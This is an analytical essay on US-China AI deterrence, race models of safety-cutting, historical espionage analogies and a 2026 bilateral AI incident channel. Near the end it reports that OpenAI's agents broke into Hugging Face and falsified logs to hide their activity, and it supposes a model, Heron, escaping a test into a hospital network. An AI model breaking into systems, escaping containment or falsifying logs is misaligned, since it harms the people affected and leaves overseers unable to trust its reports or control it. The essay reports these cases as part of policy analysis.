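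Secret spying would help China carry out sabotage, but it wouldn't deter anyone. American leaders will hold back from a bid for dominance only if they believe Beijing would notice it. If the MSS had a source inside OpenAI, it would want to hide that source, so Washington would have no reason to feel watched. Inspections would be a better deterrent, as would spying that both governments take for granted.

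MAIM also conflicts with the case for stronger security. Hendrycks and colleagues want laboratories to keep model weights away from terrorists, but they discourage states from fortifying data centres against each other. The security that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have happens to come close to this, since it should stop most criminals but not a determined state. However, an intruder who can see what a laboratory's AI agents are working on can probably copy its code as well, so access that steadies the rivalry by revealing what a laboratory's AI can do may also reveal how to build it.

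### What if the signs are unreliable?

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), accepts much of the strategic logic but doubts that either country can see well enough. He gives four reasons:

- Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm or model design can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials.
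- A breakthrough could come and go faster than an intelligence service can confirm it.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working at once.
- Spying is itself provocative, and a spy who monitors progress can also steal it.

Arnold warns that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or might miss a new model design and do nothing. He adds that a state could spread false information to look further behind than it is.

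When real bids for dominance are rare, even good indicators can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an analyst watches 100 large AI projects, only one of which is a real bid. The analyst's indicators have a 90 percent chance of flagging the real bid and a 5 percent chance of flagging each of the others. The analyst can expect about five false alarms, and any given alarm has only about a 15 percent chance of being right. These figures are invented, but they show why a government would need very good evidence before attacking.

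The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of the most advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs a red line that states can monitor and communicate clearly, and that a state must cross to do what the others want to prevent. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. MIRI objects that this comes very late, leaving little time to respond, and that laboratories will approach it gradually, with no obvious moment of crossing. Even a model's developers can't reliably predict its abilities, and they can improve it considerably after training.

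MIRI also considers the argument for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state could win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and it can't detect the violation until it has inspectors. MIRI would instead draw the line at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can see. That would be easier to enforce, but it would also stop much useful AI development.

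In September 2025, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt their proposals. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require precise thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested them by taking down the power grid. States could begin with vague warnings, make them more exact through talks, and add inspections later.

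Their point about vague warnings is persuasive, and it eases the circular problem MIRI describes, because ordinary espionage could support the first warnings. But that espionage has to be good enough, and the public record doesn't show that Beijing has ever seen an important American method before release. A vague line also doesn't help an observer who can't tell what is happening beyond it.

Much then depends on how quickly automated research could produce superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months to years. MIRI's essay notes that some people think it could happen too fast for a rival to notice and respond, which Hendrycks and Khoja take to mean days or weeks. An observer who needs a month to notice the automated research, a month to understand it and two weeks to act would be in time if the process took six months, but too late if it took three weeks.

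### Why knowing a rival's position can make a race less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams racing to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

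A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

If two teams with full enmity each have a capability drawn at random between 0 and 2, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, both choose full safety. Cutting safety slightly would raise a team's chance of winning, but the added risk of disaster would at least cancel that gain.

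If each team knows only its own capability, it will choose safety equal to half of it. To see why, suppose the rival follows this rule. Its score is then half its capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A team with capability *c* therefore wins with probability *c* − *s* and, if it wins, succeeds with probability *s*. Its expected payoff is

*s*(*c* − *s*)

which is highest when *s* = *c*/2. A weaker team takes more risk because it has less chance of winning otherwise.

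If both capabilities are known, the leader can't set its safety level higher than its lead in capability without risking defeat. The trailing team gets nothing from losing, so it will cut its own safety to zero if that could win the race. Its score then equals its whole capability, and the leader has to match that score. The table applies these rules to teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, and also gives the average risk over all possible pairs.

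| What each team knows | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster for this pair | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Its own capability | 0.6 | 40 percent | 33 percent |
| Both capabilities | 0.3 | 70 percent | 42 percent |

Full information is harmful here because the teams are close in capability. If their capabilities were instead 1.5 and 0.3, a leader who knew only its own would choose a safety level of 0.75, leaving a 25 percent risk. A leader who knew both would see that its rival couldn't catch up and would choose full safety. But close pairs are common enough in this example that full information is worse on average.

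The result also depends on enmity. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the risk at full enmity is 67 percent whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. At half the enmity, it is safer for the teams to know each other's capabilities, because the risk is 42 percent when they do and 56 percent when each knows only its own.

### What if luck can decide the race?

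Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change one important assumption. In the earlier model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In theirs, team 1 wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) ÷ (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the teams' scores, *e* is the mathematical constant of about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. When *m* is 1, a team ahead by 0.3 wins 57 percent of the time. When *m* is 10, it wins 95 percent of the time. As *m* grows without limit, their model becomes the earlier one.

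When luck plays a large part, cutting safety does little to improve a team's chances, so even close rivals have less reason to do it. Teams that learn they are far apart still cut safety less. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of both teams' capabilities is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. When *m* is about 6, a team with a lead of 0.3 wins about 86 percent of the time.

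Whether visibility makes an AI race safer therefore depends on how much a small lead is worth. If American and Chinese models keep improving steadily and both countries remain in the race, a lead of a few months matters little, and visibility should help. But a few months could be decisive if the first laboratory to automate its research could gain a permanent lead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear this outcome, and it is the condition under which visibility is most harmful in the race models. This doesn't refute their argument, because neither model lets a team sabotage its rival, but for the argument to hold, threats of sabotage would have to outweigh the pressure to cut corners.

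Both models also assume that learning a rival's capability doesn't change one's own, but espionage that reveals methods does change it. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.2 and the other team 0.3. With both capabilities known, the leader chooses safety of 0.9, and the risk of disaster is 10 percent. If the trailing team steals enough know-how to raise its capability to 0.9, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model in which a moderately hostile laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, which is another reason to worry more about stolen methods than about visible test scores.

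### Flerov, Fuchs and the missile gap

American physicists began concealing their work on nuclear fission around 1940, as an atomic bomb started to look possible. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed in foreign journals that leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a weapon, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one.

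Flerov inferred from silence that a project existed, but he couldn't tell how close the Americans were or how their bomb would work. He could make the inference because he knew the field and had seen a sudden change. A Chinese researcher would learn less from silence today, since American laboratories already withhold nearly all their methods, but might still learn something if a topic vanished from the work they do publish.

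Soviet spies supplied much more. By late 1941, Moscow had reports of British work on a bomb, and in 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied it. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to three years. The Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors, much as a Chinese developer with an American recipe still needs chips.

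This case supports the distinction between method and capability, because the stolen design helped the Soviet Union build a bomb sooner. It offers little support for MAIM. Stalin knew that another state was building a potentially decisive weapon, and his government copied it instead of sabotaging it. He didn't give his own project top priority until after Hiroshima. But the Soviet Union was a wartime ally of the United States and had no practical way to attack Los Alamos, so his choice is weak evidence of what Beijing would do. Governments have sabotaged weapons programmes, as in the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear plant, but Iran was far weaker than the states suspected of the attack.

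The United States learned of the 1949 Soviet nuclear test because aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive particles from the air. West Point's Modern War Institute reports that some senior officials still refused at first to believe that the American monopoly had ended. According to the article, the first superintelligence would probably not leave a comparable trace.

The missile gap shows what can happen when a government can't see a rival's capabilities. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. When American intelligence corrected the estimate in 1961, the Soviet Union had four and the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as an example of a state taking more risk because it wrongly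 believed it was behind.

They may give the mistake too much weight. The United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning the truth. Earlier plans may explain part of that build-up, but correcting the false belief didn't end the race. The case suggests that ignorance can start or speed up an arms race, and that better information won't necessarily stop it.

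Fear of a German atomic bomb had a similar effect. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the threat seriously, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In this case, the country that was ahead misjudged its rival. Chinese developers' open-weight models may therefore make the race a little safer by showing Americans roughly how far behind China is.

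Seeing a rival's progress sped up the space race. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had underestimated Soviet progress, launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built its first nuclear device by 1979 without setting off a race among its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues say both cases fit their model because the rivals in each were close. But they chose these few cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't confirm it.

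### Showing capability without method

History and the models both suggest that the United States could reduce some dangers by letting Beijing see what American AI can do, while keeping secret how laboratories build it. Announcing a narrow lead in a decisive race could still make both sides careless. But Beijing learns of most important capabilities within months anyway, and an accurate account is less likely than a rumour to provoke an attack on the wrong project.

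A disclosure has to be believable as well as safe. Khrushchev could make his boast whether or not it was true, and a laboratory that wanted to avoid alarming a rival could just as easily understate its model's abilities. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts are a better example of a safe, believable disclosure, because Chinese mathematicians can check the proofs without learning how OpenAI trained the model. Laboratories have no equally convenient way to show what a model can't do.

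Governments could also exchange methods for testing models before release, which would help each side interpret the other's results. Knowing how to measure hacking ability is different from knowing how to train it, but a developer can train its own model on a large set of automatically scored tests. Sharing results and general procedures would give away less than sharing the tests themselves.

Verification goes further, because it lets each side check the other's claims. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed flights over their territory. They suggest that an AI system could inspect a data centre's code and commands on site, then report only whether the operator was creating a dangerous new model. Human inspectors would be more likely to remember and pass on secrets. They acknowledge that the idea is speculative, and both governments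 would have to trust a system that neither could fully examine.

For deterrence, the most useful thing to verify would be how much of a laboratory's research AI is doing. Outsiders can't tell this by observing the building, but they could learn it without learning the laboratory's techniques. It is also the information an American company would be most reluctant to share, because it would show how soon the company's lead might grow.

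A lagging state needs a reason to accept restraint. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader would have to choose discoveries that were valuable to China but didn't help it build the technology it had given up. That would be difficult with AI, because methods that improve a medical model may improve a military one too.

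### The channel agreed in September 2026

The United States and China have begun to try disclosure on a much smaller scale. After President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for discussing AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the next exchange would take place by November.

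Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi instead called for AI to remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

The channel could give Beijing limited but timely information about an American model. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model that finds security flaws, escapes a test and enters a Chinese hospital's network. If American officials promptly warned Beijing that the intrusion was an accident, the hospital could respond. Without the warning, Chinese officials might treat the intrusion as a deliberate attack. But the warning would also reveal that an unreleased model exists and some of what it can do, though not how the laboratory made it, so an American official might be tempted to delay it.

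VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan thinks the two sides will focus on serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

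Neither government can warn the other about an incident until it learns of it. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for passing a report to the other government. Companies may also be slow to understand what happened. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

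Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited September agreement may be close to the most the current relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In race models, this situation is dangerous when a small lead is decisive, so even a modest channel may be worth having.

In prepared remarks on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November.

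On the eve of that summit, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
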